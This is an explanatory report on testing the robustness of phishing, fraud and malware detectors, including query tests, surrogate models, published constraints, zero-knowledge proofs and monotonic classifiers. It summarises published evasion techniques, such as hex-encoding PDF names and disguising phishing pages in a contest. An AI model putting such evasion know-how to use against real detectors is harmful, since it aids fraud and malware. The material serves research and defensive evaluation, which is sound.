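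Frequent retraining mainly makes stolen knowledge of the weights out of date. Google retrained its server classifier every day on about ten million examples from the previous three months. An attacker with an old copy of the weights resembles the one in the table who knew the rules but not the weights, and who needed 6.0 changes per page instead of 1.3. Retraining would hinder attackers more if it also replaced the features, but this seems to have happened rarely, if at all, in the copy that Google shipped to users. Liang and colleagues found 2,130 rules and 995 features that required guessing in version 45 of Chrome, and Lei and colleagues found the same numbers in version 72. Matching totals do not prove that the features were the same, but words chosen by the 2016 method still got pages past the older filter in 2023.

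## What outsiders cannot measure without the definitions

Anyone who downloads a table of masked payments can train a fraud detector on it and reproduce a published accuracy figure. They can also calculate how far a fraudulent payment's values would have to move before the detector accepted it, a distance researchers often treat as a measure of robustness. But the table does not show whether a fraudster could make those changes, so the distance can make a detector look much weaker or much stronger than it is.

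### One payment and two detectors

In an invented example, detector A multiplies four masked features by the weights 1, 2, 0.5 and 1, adds up the results, and raises an alarm at a score of 3 or more. A fraudulent payment has the values (1, 1, 1, 0.5), so its score is

1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 4

To get through, the payment has to lose slightly more than one point. The shortest route lowers each feature in proportion to its weight. Its length is the excess score divided by the length of the weight vector:

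(4 − 3) / √(1² + 2² + 0.5² + 1²) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.4

This route meets the threshold at (0.84, 0.68, 0.92, 0.34). Small changes to four numbers are enough, so A looks fragile.

But suppose the fraudster controls only the fourth feature and cannot take it below 0. The lowest score the fraudster can reach is then 3.5, so A always catches the payment. The point 0.4 away still exists in feature space, but the fraudster cannot make a payment that matches it.

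Suppose instead that the first and third features are both derived from the amount, and that the fraudster splits one payment of 900 euros into three of 300. This moves the first feature from 1 to 0 and the third from 1 to −1, and the score falls to 2. The new point is √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 away from the original, more than five times as far as the nearest passing point, yet the fraudster only has to make three payments instead of one.

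The distance can also rank two detectors wrongly. Detector B has the weights (0, 2, 0, 4), gives the same payment the same score of 4, and also raises an alarm at 3.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest passing point | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fraudster can only lower the fourth feature to 0 | Scores 3.5, alarm | Scores 2, passes |
| Fraudster can only split the payment | Scores 2, passes | Scores 4, alarm |

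By distance, A is the more robust of the two. Whether that is true depends on facts that are missing from the masked table.

Splitting the payment may also raise the second feature. If that feature is the number of payments the card has made that day, it will be higher by the third payment. A rise of 0.5 would bring A's score from 2 back to 3 and set off the alarm.

### Control, direction, cost and dependence

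To tell which of these cases applies, a tester has to know which features the attacker controls. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) sorts a payment's features by whether someone with a stolen card can choose or see them. The fraudster chooses some, such as the amount, and can see but not change others, such as the card number. The rest summarise earlier payments made with the card or at the shop's terminal, which the fraudster normally cannot see. A fraudster may therefore know how a bank calculates a card's average weekly spending but not know the figure for the stolen card.

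It also matters whether an attacker can raise or lower a feature's value. In *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017) studied malicious files in Adobe Flash, a format once common for web animations and games. Their detector counts 14 kinds of structural item, such as frames and images, and the uses of 4,724 classes and methods from Flash's scripting language. As in Biggio and colleagues' keyword experiment on PDFs, the simulated attacker could only add content, since deletions can break a file. The attacker therefore could not make a malicious file with twelve scripts match the script count of a harmless file with three.

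Costs are harder to establish, even for insiders. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), Melo, Bravo and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, interviewed experts and set a cost for each thing a card fraudster might change. The values, which they call illustrative, are scaled so that all the most extreme changes together cost 100. Disguising the network connection costs 3 and faking the location 4. Shifting the time of a payment costs up to 18, changing the amount up to 26, and switching to a different card 49.

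Experts also disagree about what counts as a cost. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021), a study from Sony, treats changing a field as costly if a human investigator is likely to check that field. Lunghi and colleagues reply that investigators see only the few payments that look most suspicious, so a fraud that gets past the automatic checks does not need to look natural.

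Finally, features depend on one another. Melo and colleagues give the example of a feature that counts a card's payments in the past 24 hours. In a table, a tester can change this count from 5 to 12 by typing a new number. To make the same change with real payments, a fraudster would have to move several other payments into the 24-hour window, which would alter every other feature that includes them. A single action can also change many features. If the fraudster switches cards, the count goes back to 1, and so does every other count tied to the old card.

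Masked values and labels are a poor guide to what an attacker would find hard to change, even though columns that depend on one another tend to move together. They show how malicious files have differed from harmless ones so far. Tong and colleagues tested a related idea on SL2013, the version of the PDF detector Hidost that looks for 6,087 structural paths. They identified eight "conserved" features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function. They then used a standard statistical method to choose the eight features that best separated malicious files from harmless ones, and only three of these were conserved. They explain that many signs of a malicious file, such as a missing author's name, come from attackers' laziness.

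### Errors in both directions

Pierazzi and colleagues found that a feature-space measure had overstated the robustness of a real detector. They attacked Drebin and the version hardened with a limit on each feature's weight. The hardened version had looked much more robust because evading it takes changes to many more features. But each piece of a harmless app they transplanted brought in several features at once. Except for apps that crashed their software, they got a working version of every malicious app past both detectors. Evading the hardened detector changed the apps' size and other general statistics little more than evading the original did.

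Each piece of code also brought in some features as side effects. To estimate these in advance, Pierazzi and colleagues put each piece into an almost empty app, ran the feature extractor, and recorded every feature that appeared. They discarded any piece whose features, taken together, counted towards "malicious". An outsider without the extractor could not make this estimate.

Tong and colleagues' retraining experiments show how much the kind of detector matters. The table shows how many of 100 malicious files EvadeML failed to disguise before and after the detectors were retrained on altered feature vectors. For comparison, Tong and colleagues also retrained the detectors on EvadeML's own files.

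| Detector | Original | Retrained on altered vectors | Retrained on EvadeML's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost, later version | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| Copy of PDFrate | 2 | 100 | 96 |

Someone with only masked columns could not tell whether their detector was more like the copy of PDFrate or the other two. Tong and colleagues repeated the vector-based retraining while keeping fixed the conserved features, the few that an attacker could not freely change. The figures rose to 87 for SL2013 and 100 for the later Hidost, so knowing which features to fix closed most of the gap.

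A small change in the feature definitions can affect robustness as much as retraining. Tong and colleagues also built a version of the PDFrate copy that records only whether each value is zero. Both versions separated ordinary malicious files from harmless ones almost perfectly, so their accuracy figures would be practically the same. But of the 100 files EvadeML tried to disguise, 98 got past the original copy and none got past the simplified one.

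Feature-space tests can also make a detector look too weak, as when PDFrate's designers altered six features in ways that hardly worked on real files. Cartella and colleagues found the same problem in tests on 1,000 loan applications from a public German data set, in which they treated rejected applications as frauds. When they ran the attack program HopSkipJump without limiting the values it could produce, 87 per cent of them were impossible, such as fractions where the form needs a whole number.

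Cartella and colleagues then required realistic values and did not allow changes to four fields, including the applicant's age and credit history. Every attack still succeeded. In one case, changing the status of the applicant's current account was enough. Whether a real applicant could do that depends on whether the lender relies on the form or checks its own records. The researchers could at least choose which fields to protect, because the columns in this data set have names.

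### Guessing what the attacker controls

Lunghi and colleagues did not have that option with the best-known masked fraud data, the European card payments from September 2013, even though one of them, Gianluca Bontempi, had helped to compile the data set. They randomly divided the columns into three groups: those the attacker could control, those it could only see, and those it could not see. They acknowledge that these roles have no real meaning, but varying the size of the groups let them measure how much the attacker's control matters.

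They compared two attacks. A mimicry attack fits a statistical distribution to genuine payments and draws values from it. FRAUD-RLA, their own attack, starts with no data and learns by trial and error, earning a point whenever a payment gets through. The table gives the percentage of frauds that got past a random forest and a neural network. The FRAUD-RLA figures are averages over 4,000 attempts, while the mimicry figures are for the best of several versions.

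| Columns the attacker controls | Forest, mimicry | Forest, FRAUD-RLA | Network, mimicry | Network, FRAUD-RLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| Three quarters | 91 | 90 | 58 | 94 |
| Half | 71 | 89 | 41 | 95 |
| One quarter | 34 | 64 | 26 | 96 |

The attacker could not see the remaining columns, except in the last row, where a quarter of all columns were visible but fixed.

Under mimicry, the forest lets through 99 per cent of frauds or 34 per cent, depending on which columns the attacker is assumed to control, and nobody can check that assumption against the masked data. The 99 per cent in the top row assumes control of every column. An attacker with that much control can submit the values of a typical genuine payment, so the figure mostly confirms that the forest accepts genuine payments. The test does not show whether such a payment would still be a fraud. Every useful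 detector fails when the attacker controls every column, so a researcher cannot use that assumption as a cautious default.

Which model is more robust also depends on the attack. In every row, the network resists mimicry better than the forest does but resists FRAUD-RLA less well.

No real fraudster has the kind of control that these random groups represent. Because most of the masked columns are weighted sums, changing one original feature would simultaneously shift every column that includes it, in fixed proportions. A rule such as "the attacker can only raise this value" would not translate into a limit on any single masked column. To test the model against a realistic fraudster, a researcher would need to know both the weights and what the original features mean.

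Lunghi and colleagues also ran their attacks on simulated payments, whose features have known meanings. The forest and the network each classified 89 per cent of ordinary payments correctly. The most realistic attacker in the simulation controls the payment but not the card's history or the terminal's. Across 4,000 attempts, FRAUD-RLA got an average of 28 per cent of this attacker's payments past the forest and 97 per cent past the network.

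### What a failed attack proves

Some owners let outsiders submit real objects for scoring. This avoids impossible feature vectors, because the owner's extractor computes the features, including any side effects of the tester's changes. If a malicious file gets through and still works, the tester has proved that the detector can be evaded, even without knowing any feature definitions.

Cartella and colleagues did this with a fraud detector in commercial use. They altered 44 fraudulent transactions until they passed a surrogate model, then submitted them to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than before and automatically accepted six. The researchers kept all other details confidential. The six acceptances prove that the detector has a weakness, but with only 44 attempts, the success rate of 13.6 per cent is a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from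 about 6 to 27 per cent.

A failed test is much weaker evidence. If each altered transaction had a 13.6 per cent chance of passing, a tester who submitted seven would see all seven fail more than a third of the time.

Larger tests can rule out high success rates for a particular attack. If each trial succeeds with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5 per cent:

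(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 failures in 300 trials, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials, all of them failures. Even a success rate of 1 per cent can be serious, since a criminal who sends 10,000 phishing pages would expect 100 of them to get through.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the inputs resemble those the detector will receive in use. Suppose a tester makes 30 variants of each of ten files, and all 300 fail. If variants of the same file tend to fail together, the 300 failures may give little more information than ten independent ones, which would give an upper bound of about 26 per cent.

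An attacker who learns from each attempt breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. When FRAUD-RLA controlled every feature of the simulated payments, its success rate against the forest averaged 15 per cent over the first 300 attempts, 37 per cent over the first 1,000 and 75 per cent over all 4,000, so about 88 per cent of the last 3,000 attempts succeeded. A tester who stopped after 300 attempts would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness.

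Most importantly, the bound applies only to the attack the tester ran. In the simulation just described, the best mimicry attack got 86 per cent of payments past the same forest. It needed a sample of genuine payments but no practice on the detector. EvadeML disguised none of the 100 files when tested against Tong and colleagues' simplified copy of PDFrate, so its success rate on similar files is probably below 3 per cent. But the same detector was highly vulnerable to another attack, MalGAN.

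### Fitting the attack to the defence

A fair test of a defence has to be adaptive, meaning that the tester studies how the defence works and designs an attack around it. Ready-made attacks can give badly misleading results. Cartella and colleagues ran three attacks from a widely used software library against their loan model, and all three failed every time. The attacks were set up for a model that rejects applications scoring above 0.5, so each stopped as soon as the score fell below that, but this model rejected anything above 0.192. With the correct threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time.

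A tester with query access could have noticed that mistake, because the model would have kept rejecting the altered applications. Mistakes about features are harder to notice. If a tester repeatedly edits the text of a page and the detector's output never changes, the detector may be robust, or it may not measure the text at all.

A tester who knows a detector's features can attack it with MalGAN, which otherwise requires only the detector's verdicts. MalGAN trains one neural network to imitate the detector and another to choose which features to add to a malicious file. Tong and colleagues tried it on three PDF detectors that had withstood EvadeML, an attack that does not use the feature list. In most cases, MalGAN disguised every file.

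This comparison is an imperfect measure of how much the feature list helps a tester, because two of the three detectors had been retrained specifically against EvadeML, and MalGAN changed feature vectors without building the PDFs. Tong and colleagues consider MalGAN's changes realistic because an attacker could add the corresponding objects to a file. Still, a tester without the feature list could have run EvadeML but not MalGAN, and would have reported that all three detectors were robust.

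Pierazzi and colleagues gave their simulated attacker complete knowledge of Drebin, citing Kerckhoffs's principle and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 paper by Carlini and others. Lunghi and colleagues accept the principle in general but think that criminals rarely get complete knowledge of a bank's system on a scale that matters. Their more limited attacker lacks the trained weights and the histories of cards and terminals but still knows how the bank constructs its features, which most outside testers do not know.

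Some weaknesses are in the extractor. The PDF format allows a file to spell a name such as "/JavaScript" in hexadecimal codes, and PDF readers treat both spellings as the same name. The extractor in the PDFrate copy does not decode them, so it does not count the script. Tong and colleagues wrote an attack that replaces seven such names with codes. The copy retrained on EvadeML's files resisted 96 per cent of EvadeML's attacks, but only about 30 per cent of Tong's.

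Anyone could make this edit without knowing the detector, and a tester with query access might try it by chance. Tong and colleagues chose it because they knew how the extractor read names. A researcher with only the published feature vectors could not have found the flaw, because the extractor misses the script before it produces the vector.

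## Testing a model without seeing its definitions

A tester who doesn't know what a detector measures can still learn something about its robustness, most simply by attacking it and seeing what gets through. The owner can make stronger tests possible by releasing some information but not the definitions, or by building a detector that doesn't depend on keeping them secret.

| Method | What the owner provides | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
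|---|---|---|---|
| Query test | A way to submit objects | These attacks rarely succeed within this budget | Other attacks and larger budgets |
| Surrogate model | A way to submit objects | Few of the files altered on the surrogate pass the target | Weaknesses that the surrogate lacks |
| Published constraints | The model, masked vectors, and the effect and cost of each action | The least cost of evasion using the listed actions | Actions missing from the list |
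| Proof of a test score | A commitment to the model and a cryptographic proof | The committed model got that score | Inputs outside the test |
| Proof of local robustness | The same, plus the model's architecture | No small change to one vector alters the verdict | Larger changes |
| Monotonic design | Evidence about the features and the model | No allowed change can hide a file that the detector catches | Files it misses anyway, and changes the designers ruled out |

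### Query tests with a fixed budget

To audit a model by querying it, the tester decides in advance which files to use, which edits to try and how many attempts each file gets. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) tested four commercial antivirus products and two learned detectors this way in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, using 1,000 malicious Windows programs. Whenever a detector caught a program, they made a randomly chosen edit that kept it working, such as appending bytes or importing an unused function, and scanned it again. They stopped when the detector missed the file or after ten edits.

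The edits got 783 files past the antivirus product labelled AV1, 215 past AV4 and 130 past AV3. Only 20 got past MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and 3 past the other learned detector, which looks for short byte sequences. Stopping at ten edits probably made the antivirus products look more robust than they were, because the number of files getting past them was still rising at the tenth edit. No more files got past the byte-sequence detector after the third edit or past MalConv after the fourth.

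These counts leave out malware that a detector missed before anyone edited it. On the full test set, AV3 missed 19.5 per cent of malicious files and AV4 missed 8.1 per cent. If the 1,000 files were typical, AV3 missed about 195 before editing and 325 in total, while AV4 missed about 81 before editing and 296 in total. AV3 had fewer evasions but, by this estimate, missed more malware overall, so a tester should publish both the number of evasions and the total missed.

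In a different kind of attack, Fleshman and colleagues inserted malicious code into 13,560 harmless programs, using a tool that builds the attack largely from instructions already in the program. The byte-sequence detector flagged 15.3 per cent of the infected files and MalConv 18.8 per cent, but both had wrongly flagged most of those files before the infection. The infection raised their detection rates by only 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points, compared with 22.1 for AV4. A customer would therefore have been wrong to take the learned detectors' strong resistance to random edits as a sign of general robustness.

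The team could investigate this failure because one of the detectors was its own. It trained a new byte-sequence model specifically to recognise infected files, and that model was right 97.6 per cent of the time. The features therefore held enough information to reveal the attack, but the original training data had too few examples of it. Someone who could only query the detector could not have told whether the features or the training data were at fault.

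Query tests also need some cooperation from the owner. The products' licences barred Fleshman and colleagues from naming the products in a published comparison, so customers cannot use the results to choose between them. The team also switched off any cloud features that could have uploaded its private files, so the test did not cover any protection those features add.

### What contests add

A model's owner can invite many people to attack it at once. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a contest in which entrants received ten phishing pages and could query seven hidden models. They earned a point each time an altered page scored below 0.1 on a model but still looked exactly the same in a browser. The maximum score was 70 points, and the organisers broke ties by the number of queries. A full set of entries used 70 queries.

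Four of the nine entrants got all 70 points. The winner, a team from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries, and the next two used 343 and 608. The Kaspersky team encoded each phishing page as a block of meaningless characters, mixed in Bible verses to make the text look more natural, and added a script that rebuilt the page in the browser. The third-placed entrant went through a list of popular websites until he found that Adobe's home page passed all seven models, and hid the encoded phishing page inside it.

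One skilled team needed 320 queries to evade the models, so the minimum is at most 320. The company's own testers had used about 5,000, even though they knew something about the models, so an internal test alone would have overestimated the number needed about fifteenfold.

It would be risky to treat low scores in a contest as evidence of robustness. The other five entrants scored between 3 and 48 points, and the one with 3 points made 110,222 queries. If only those five had entered, CUJO AI would have seen no score above 48 after more than 110,000 queries, even though the models were the same.

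### Checking a surrogate against the target

A surrogate model lets the tester make most attempts in private. The tester trains it on the target's verdicts, using features the tester chooses, then attacks the surrogate and submits the altered files to the target.

A tester needs to know whether the surrogate and the target classify altered files the same way, including those the surrogate still flagged as malicious. Agreement on ordinary files is a less useful measure, since the attack on PDFrate succeeded even with a surrogate that often misclassified such files.

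Suppose a tester alters 500 malicious files and 50 of them evade the surrogate. The tester submits those 50 to the target, and 40 evade it too. The success rate is 8 per cent, but only if the target would detect all of the other 450. To check, the tester submits a random 50 of those 450, and 5 evade the target, which suggests that about 45 of the 450 would. The estimate for all 500 files rises to 85, or 17 per cent. The second sample is small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 28 per cent.

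The surrogate's robustness is weak evidence of the target's. Fleshman and colleagues used their byte-sequence detector to find the most suspicious part of each malicious file. They overwrote each half of the file in turn, selected the half whose overwriting lowered the score more, and repeated the process within that half until the region was no longer than 2,048 bytes. Overwriting that region got only 0.13 per cent of files past the byte-sequence detector, but it noticeably reduced detection by the antivirus products, especially AV1. The team did not measure how well its detector agreed with the products, and some of the overwritten files may no longer have worked.

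Tests on a surrogate cannot certify the target model's robustness, even if the two models agree on 99.9 per cent of altered files, because an attacker will look for files in the other 0.1 per cent.

### Publishing what an attacker can change

The masked payment data did not show which features a fraudster could change or at what cost. An owner could publish that information without the feature definitions. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) lists factors that designers of attacks on tabular data have considered, including whether the attacker can change a feature, its type, its permitted range, the cost and benefit of changing it, and how it relates to other features.

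Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, used constraints on feature values to attack neural networks trained on five data sets. One data set describes web addresses, some of them used for phishing, with 63 features and 14 rules that relate those features. The hostname cannot be longer than the whole address, for example, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. The attack program searches for a vector of feature values that changes the model's classification without breaking a rule. It could work just as well if the features were identified only by column number, with rules such as "column 4 cannot exceed column 9".

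This information was enough to show large differences in robustness between the models. Five networks with ordinary training had accuracies between 92.5 and 94.4 per cent on the web addresses, but under attack their accuracies ranged from 8.9 to 58.0 per cent. Attacks that ignored the rules could not replace attacks that obeyed them, because Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to the two kinds of attack in networks with ordinary training.

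Only the owner of masked data could supply such a list. Simonetto and colleagues considered only data sets with clearly defined features, and after an extensive search they found just five that met all their requirements.

Ranges and rules still don't give the cost of a real action, which may change several features at once. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) uses a more convenient form, the perturbation vector. This is the feature vector of an altered program minus that of the original, so it includes any side effects. A model's owner could calculate these vectors with its own extractor and publish each one with a cost.

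The two invented fraud detectors from the previous section show how a tester could use them. Suppose the owner publishes two actions without saying what they are, and a fraudster can use each one once:

- Action 1 costs 2 euros and changes the four features by (−1, +0.5, −2, 0).
- Action 2 costs 5 euros and changes them by (0, 0, 0, −0.5).

Both detectors give the original payment a score of 4 and raise an alarm at 3 or more. Detector A has the weights (1, 2, 0.5, 1), so action 1 lowers its score to 3 and action 2 lowers it to 3.5. Either action alone still triggers the alarm, but together they lower the score to 2.5, so evading A costs at least 7 euros. Detector B has the weights (0, 2, 0, 4), and action 2 alone lowers its score to 2, so evading B costs 5 euros. The tester can work this out without learning that action 1 means splitting the payment into three.

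A test that relies on the owner's list of possible attacker actions, with a fixed vector of feature changes for each, can miss attacks if the list is incomplete. The owner may leave out an action to make the detector look better, or may not know about it. For example, the owner of a PDF detector that cannot read names spelled in hexadecimal codes would be unlikely to list that trick unless it already knew of the flaw. A fixed vector also describes changes to some features more accurately than others. Adding a kilobyte to a file always raises its size by the same amount, but it changes the proportion of each byte value much more in a small file than in a large one.

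Constraints can also reveal the definitions. In the botnet data that Simonetto and colleagues used, one constraint limits packets to 1,500 bytes, which any network engineer would recognise even if the column had no name. If an action were labelled "append 1,000 bytes", a column that rose by exactly 1,000 would almost certainly be the file size. Ranges can reveal facts about people too. The researchers set the ranges for their loan data from the most extreme values in the training set, each of which belongs to a real loan. An owner can reduce these leaks by rescaling the columns, widening the ranges and leaving the actions unnamed, but outsiders who also have the feature values could still test their guesses, as outsiders did with Elliptic's data.

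It is less clear how much the list would help a criminal. A related paper, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), concludes that attackers who work with feature vectors need to know the relations between features to produce valid examples. But a phisher who edits a real page does not need to know that its hostname must be shorter than its address, because that rule holds for every real page. The costs would be more useful, since they show which changes the owner considers easy, but the phisher would still have to find out what those changes were.

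### Proving a score without revealing the model

A tester who receives only a published score has to trust that the owner ran the test honestly. A zero-knowledge proof removes part of that need. It is a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, apply it to test scores in four steps:

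1. The owner converts the model into a form that the proof system can handle and commits to it by publishing a hash of its weights. The hash does not reveal the weights, but the owner cannot swap in different weights without changing it.
2. The owner runs the model on a chosen test set.
3. For each test input, the owner produces a proof that a model with that hash gives the stated output. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score, or the owner can prove the total and keep the individual outputs private.
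4. Later, a customer can challenge the owner to prove that the same model produced a particular verdict, so that the owner cannot certify one model and use another.

The proofs still reveal the general type of model, and someone could use the individual outputs to train a copy.

Producing a proof takes far longer than running the model. South and colleagues needed 2.9 seconds per input for a random forest with only about 80 parameters, while checking the proof took 0.02 seconds. At that rate, proving the verdicts on 10,000 files would take about eight hours, and a forest as large as PDFrate's would take longer. Proving one output of a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds. Newer systems are much faster. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports about 14 seconds for a model of that size on a laptop. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 33.6 seconds for a model with seven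 billion parameters and an input of 1,024 tokens, 341 times as long as running it without a proof. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), still describes proof systems for language models as early-stage infrastructure.

These proofs start from the model's input, which for an ordinary detector is the feature vector. South and colleagues, for example, assume that their language model's tokenizer is public. If the program that extracts features is secret, the person checking the proof cannot tell whether a vector came from a given file. The owner would also have to commit to the extractor and prove that it turned the file into the vector. For PDFs, that would mean translating a whole file parser into the arithmetic that proofs use, which could well take more computation than proving the model's output.

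A valid proof can also certify a misleading score. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) consider a dishonest owner who sees the test data before committing to a model. The owner forges training data so that the model does well on the test data but badly on other data. In one experiment, the model scored over 99 per cent on the test data and less than 30 per cent on new data from the same source. They examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Proofs of correct training, such as those *ZKBoost* (2026) provides for a popular tree-based method, would not prevent this, because the owner trains the model correctly on the forged data.

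Luck and colleagues recommend that the owner commit to the model and that the auditor then test it on data independent of the model and its training data. Reusing a test set is risky because the owner may have learned much of it during an earlier audit.

With fresh data, the proof establishes that the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, but the detector could still miss all the malware in the test after one simple edit to each file. The owner could also add edited files to the test and prove those results, but South and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof is only as useful as the evaluation behind it.

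### Proofs about inputs that nobody tried

An owner can also prove that a private neural network gives the same verdict for every vector in which no feature differs from an agreed vector by more than a chosen amount, ε. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this called PANDA. It encloses each curved step of the network's calculation between two straight lines, then works out the most extreme outputs that those lines allow. The owner searches for suitable lines outside the proof and proves only that they are valid, which saves a great deal of computing.

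PANDA took five minutes to produce a proof for a network with 2.9 million parameters and ten seconds to check it. *FairProof* (2024), an earlier system that issues private certificates of fairness, was practical for small networks and tabular data.

The calculation is short for a detector that adds up weighted features. Detector A's weights total 4.5, so changing each feature by at most 0.2 can lower the score by at most 0.9. The fraudulent payment would still score 3.1 and raise the alarm. The owner could therefore truthfully prove that A is robust for ε = 0.2. But the fraudster who spends 7 euros changes the third feature by 2, far more than this ε allows, and avoids detection. A tester needs the kind of information in the published constraints to choose a meaningful ε, or to know that no single ε is meaningful. Zhong and colleagues also assume that both sides know the starting vector and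 the network's architecture, so here too an owner with a secret extractor would have to prove where the vector came from.

### Robustness that survives publication

Some designers avoid the problem by using only features that attackers can increase but not decrease. For example, a malware author can easily make a program read extra files, but may not be able to stop it reading the files it needs. The designer can then train a monotonic classifier, whose score never falls when a feature rises. Even attackers who know everything about the classifier can't lower a file's score, so they can't change a file it detects into one it misses.

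Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a monotonic detector from about 100,000 features of Windows programs. They had to redefine or drop many of the features in an existing detector. They set the signature feature to 1 when a trusted signature is missing, because an attacker can easily remove a digital signature but cannot easily obtain one from a trusted company. Attackers can also switch from one packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) to another, so they replaced the separate features for each packer with one that records whether the program uses any. They dropped network addresses because attackers can change them at will.

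Averaged over five test periods, the monotonic detector caught 61.9 per cent of malware, with false alarms on 1.0 per cent of harmless files. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6 per cent, with 0.9 per cent false alarms. Incer and colleagues describe the difference of about 13 percentage points as detection lost in exchange for security. They recovered most of it by flagging any file that either kind of detector flagged. This combination caught 73 per cent of malware with about 1 per cent false alarms. Attackers limited to the allowed changes could not hide 56 per cent of all the malware from it, but they could still try to hide the other 17 per cent, which only the ordinary detector caught.

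Gimenez and colleagues state formally that such a guarantee holds if no change an attacker can make lowers any feature's value and no rise in a feature's value lowers the score. They chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without a program's source code, such as the number of sections in the file. They compared these with EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features, and ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files for each detector.

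The table gives their results for detectors built from boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and for ERDALT, their own neural network. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

| Features | Detector | AUC, % | Files that resisted all eight attacks, % |
|---|---|---|---|
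| 40 chosen | Boosted trees | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| 40 chosen | Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2 | 100 |
| EMBER | Boosted trees | 97.5 | 75.0 |
| EMBER | Monotonic boosted trees | 92.7 | 73.5 |
| EMBER | ERDALT | 93.0 | 96.0 |

A monotonic model gave no protection with EMBER because many EMBER features can go down as well as up. Some record proportions, for example, and an attacker can lower the proportion of one byte value by adding other bytes. With the 40 chosen features, the ordinary trees resisted the attacks almost as well as the monotonic ones and had a much higher AUC. However, the ordinary trees' 99 per cent applies only to those eight attacks, each of which had 60 seconds per file, whereas the monotonic trees' 100 per cent follows from a proof that covers every combination of changes in M. The guarantee lowered AUC by 16 points, which few owners would accept for a detector used on its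 own.

ERDALT tries to reduce that drawback by learning which combinations of features an attacker cannot lower. For example, a malware author can replace the Windows function CreateFile with the similar CreateFileEx, which lowers one count and raises the other but leaves their sum unchanged. ERDALT learns these combinations from examples of attacks and feeds them to a monotonic network. Its robustness would be guaranteed if the training examples included every perturbation vector an attacker could produce. Because the examples are only a sample, Gimenez and colleagues claim only that ERDALT is robust in experiments.

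These guarantees still depend on human judgement about what belongs in M. Incer and colleagues assume that removing an imported function is too much trouble for most attackers, but it may not be for one who wrote the malware and has its source code. An attacker could also break the guarantee by writing names in hexadecimal codes, if that lowered a count that was supposed only to rise.

An owner with a monotonic detector has little security reason to hide its features, but may still want to keep them from competitors. In that case, the owner can publish a list of edits and claim that none of them lowers a file's score. A tester who can query the detector for scores can then make those edits to many files, and a single drop in score disproves the claim. Proving the claim is harder, because someone has to examine the feature definitions and the model.

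## Showing the definitions to auditors, regulators and courts

An owner can show the feature definitions in confidence to a hired auditor, a regulator or a judge, which should keep them from both criminals and competitors. Everyone else then has to rely on the examiner's conclusions. How much they can trust those conclusions depends on what the examiner saw and was free to publish.

### Levels of access

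Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access that an auditor might have:

- Black-box access, which is the same as query access: the auditor submits inputs and sees outputs.
- Grey-box access, which adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output.
- White-box access, which covers the whole system, including its weights, and lets the auditor retrain it.
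- De facto white-box access, which lets the auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights.
- Outside-the-box access, which covers how the developers built and use the system. It can include source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

Casper and colleagues mostly discuss neural networks, and a detector with hand-written features does not quite fit their scheme. An auditor could receive every weight in the scoring model and still not know what the features were, as with Chrome's phishing filter before researchers decoded its hashes. To test such a detector thoroughly, an auditor also needs the extractor's source code, which Casper and colleagues class as outside-the-box information. A contract for "full access to the model" might not include that code.

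### What an auditor gains from seeing inside

Casper and colleagues agree that failed query attacks prove little. They add that auditors with only query access cannot test components separately, and that an owner who knows the test cases in advance can correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor with the weights can calculate gradients directly, as Miao and colleagues did with Chrome's neural network. Many attacks that rely on queries can only estimate gradients, and do so slowly. For a smooth model with 135 inputs, changing one input at a time takes 136 queries per estimate, assuming the auditor can set each input freely.

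Internal access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect answers and look for signs of bias. With internal access, the auditor can check whether the network's internal values reveal the user's politics. If they do not, the chatbot probably isn't tailoring its answers. Auditors can settle some questions of this kind more simply with a feature list. If none of a phishing detector's features depends on the page's text, an auditor who reads the definitions knows that rewording the page cannot change the verdict.

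Source code and development records show auditors where to look. An auditor with Elliptic's code could have seen at once that its address histories extended years past the transactions. Šafář and colleagues discovered this only by decoding the masked columns.

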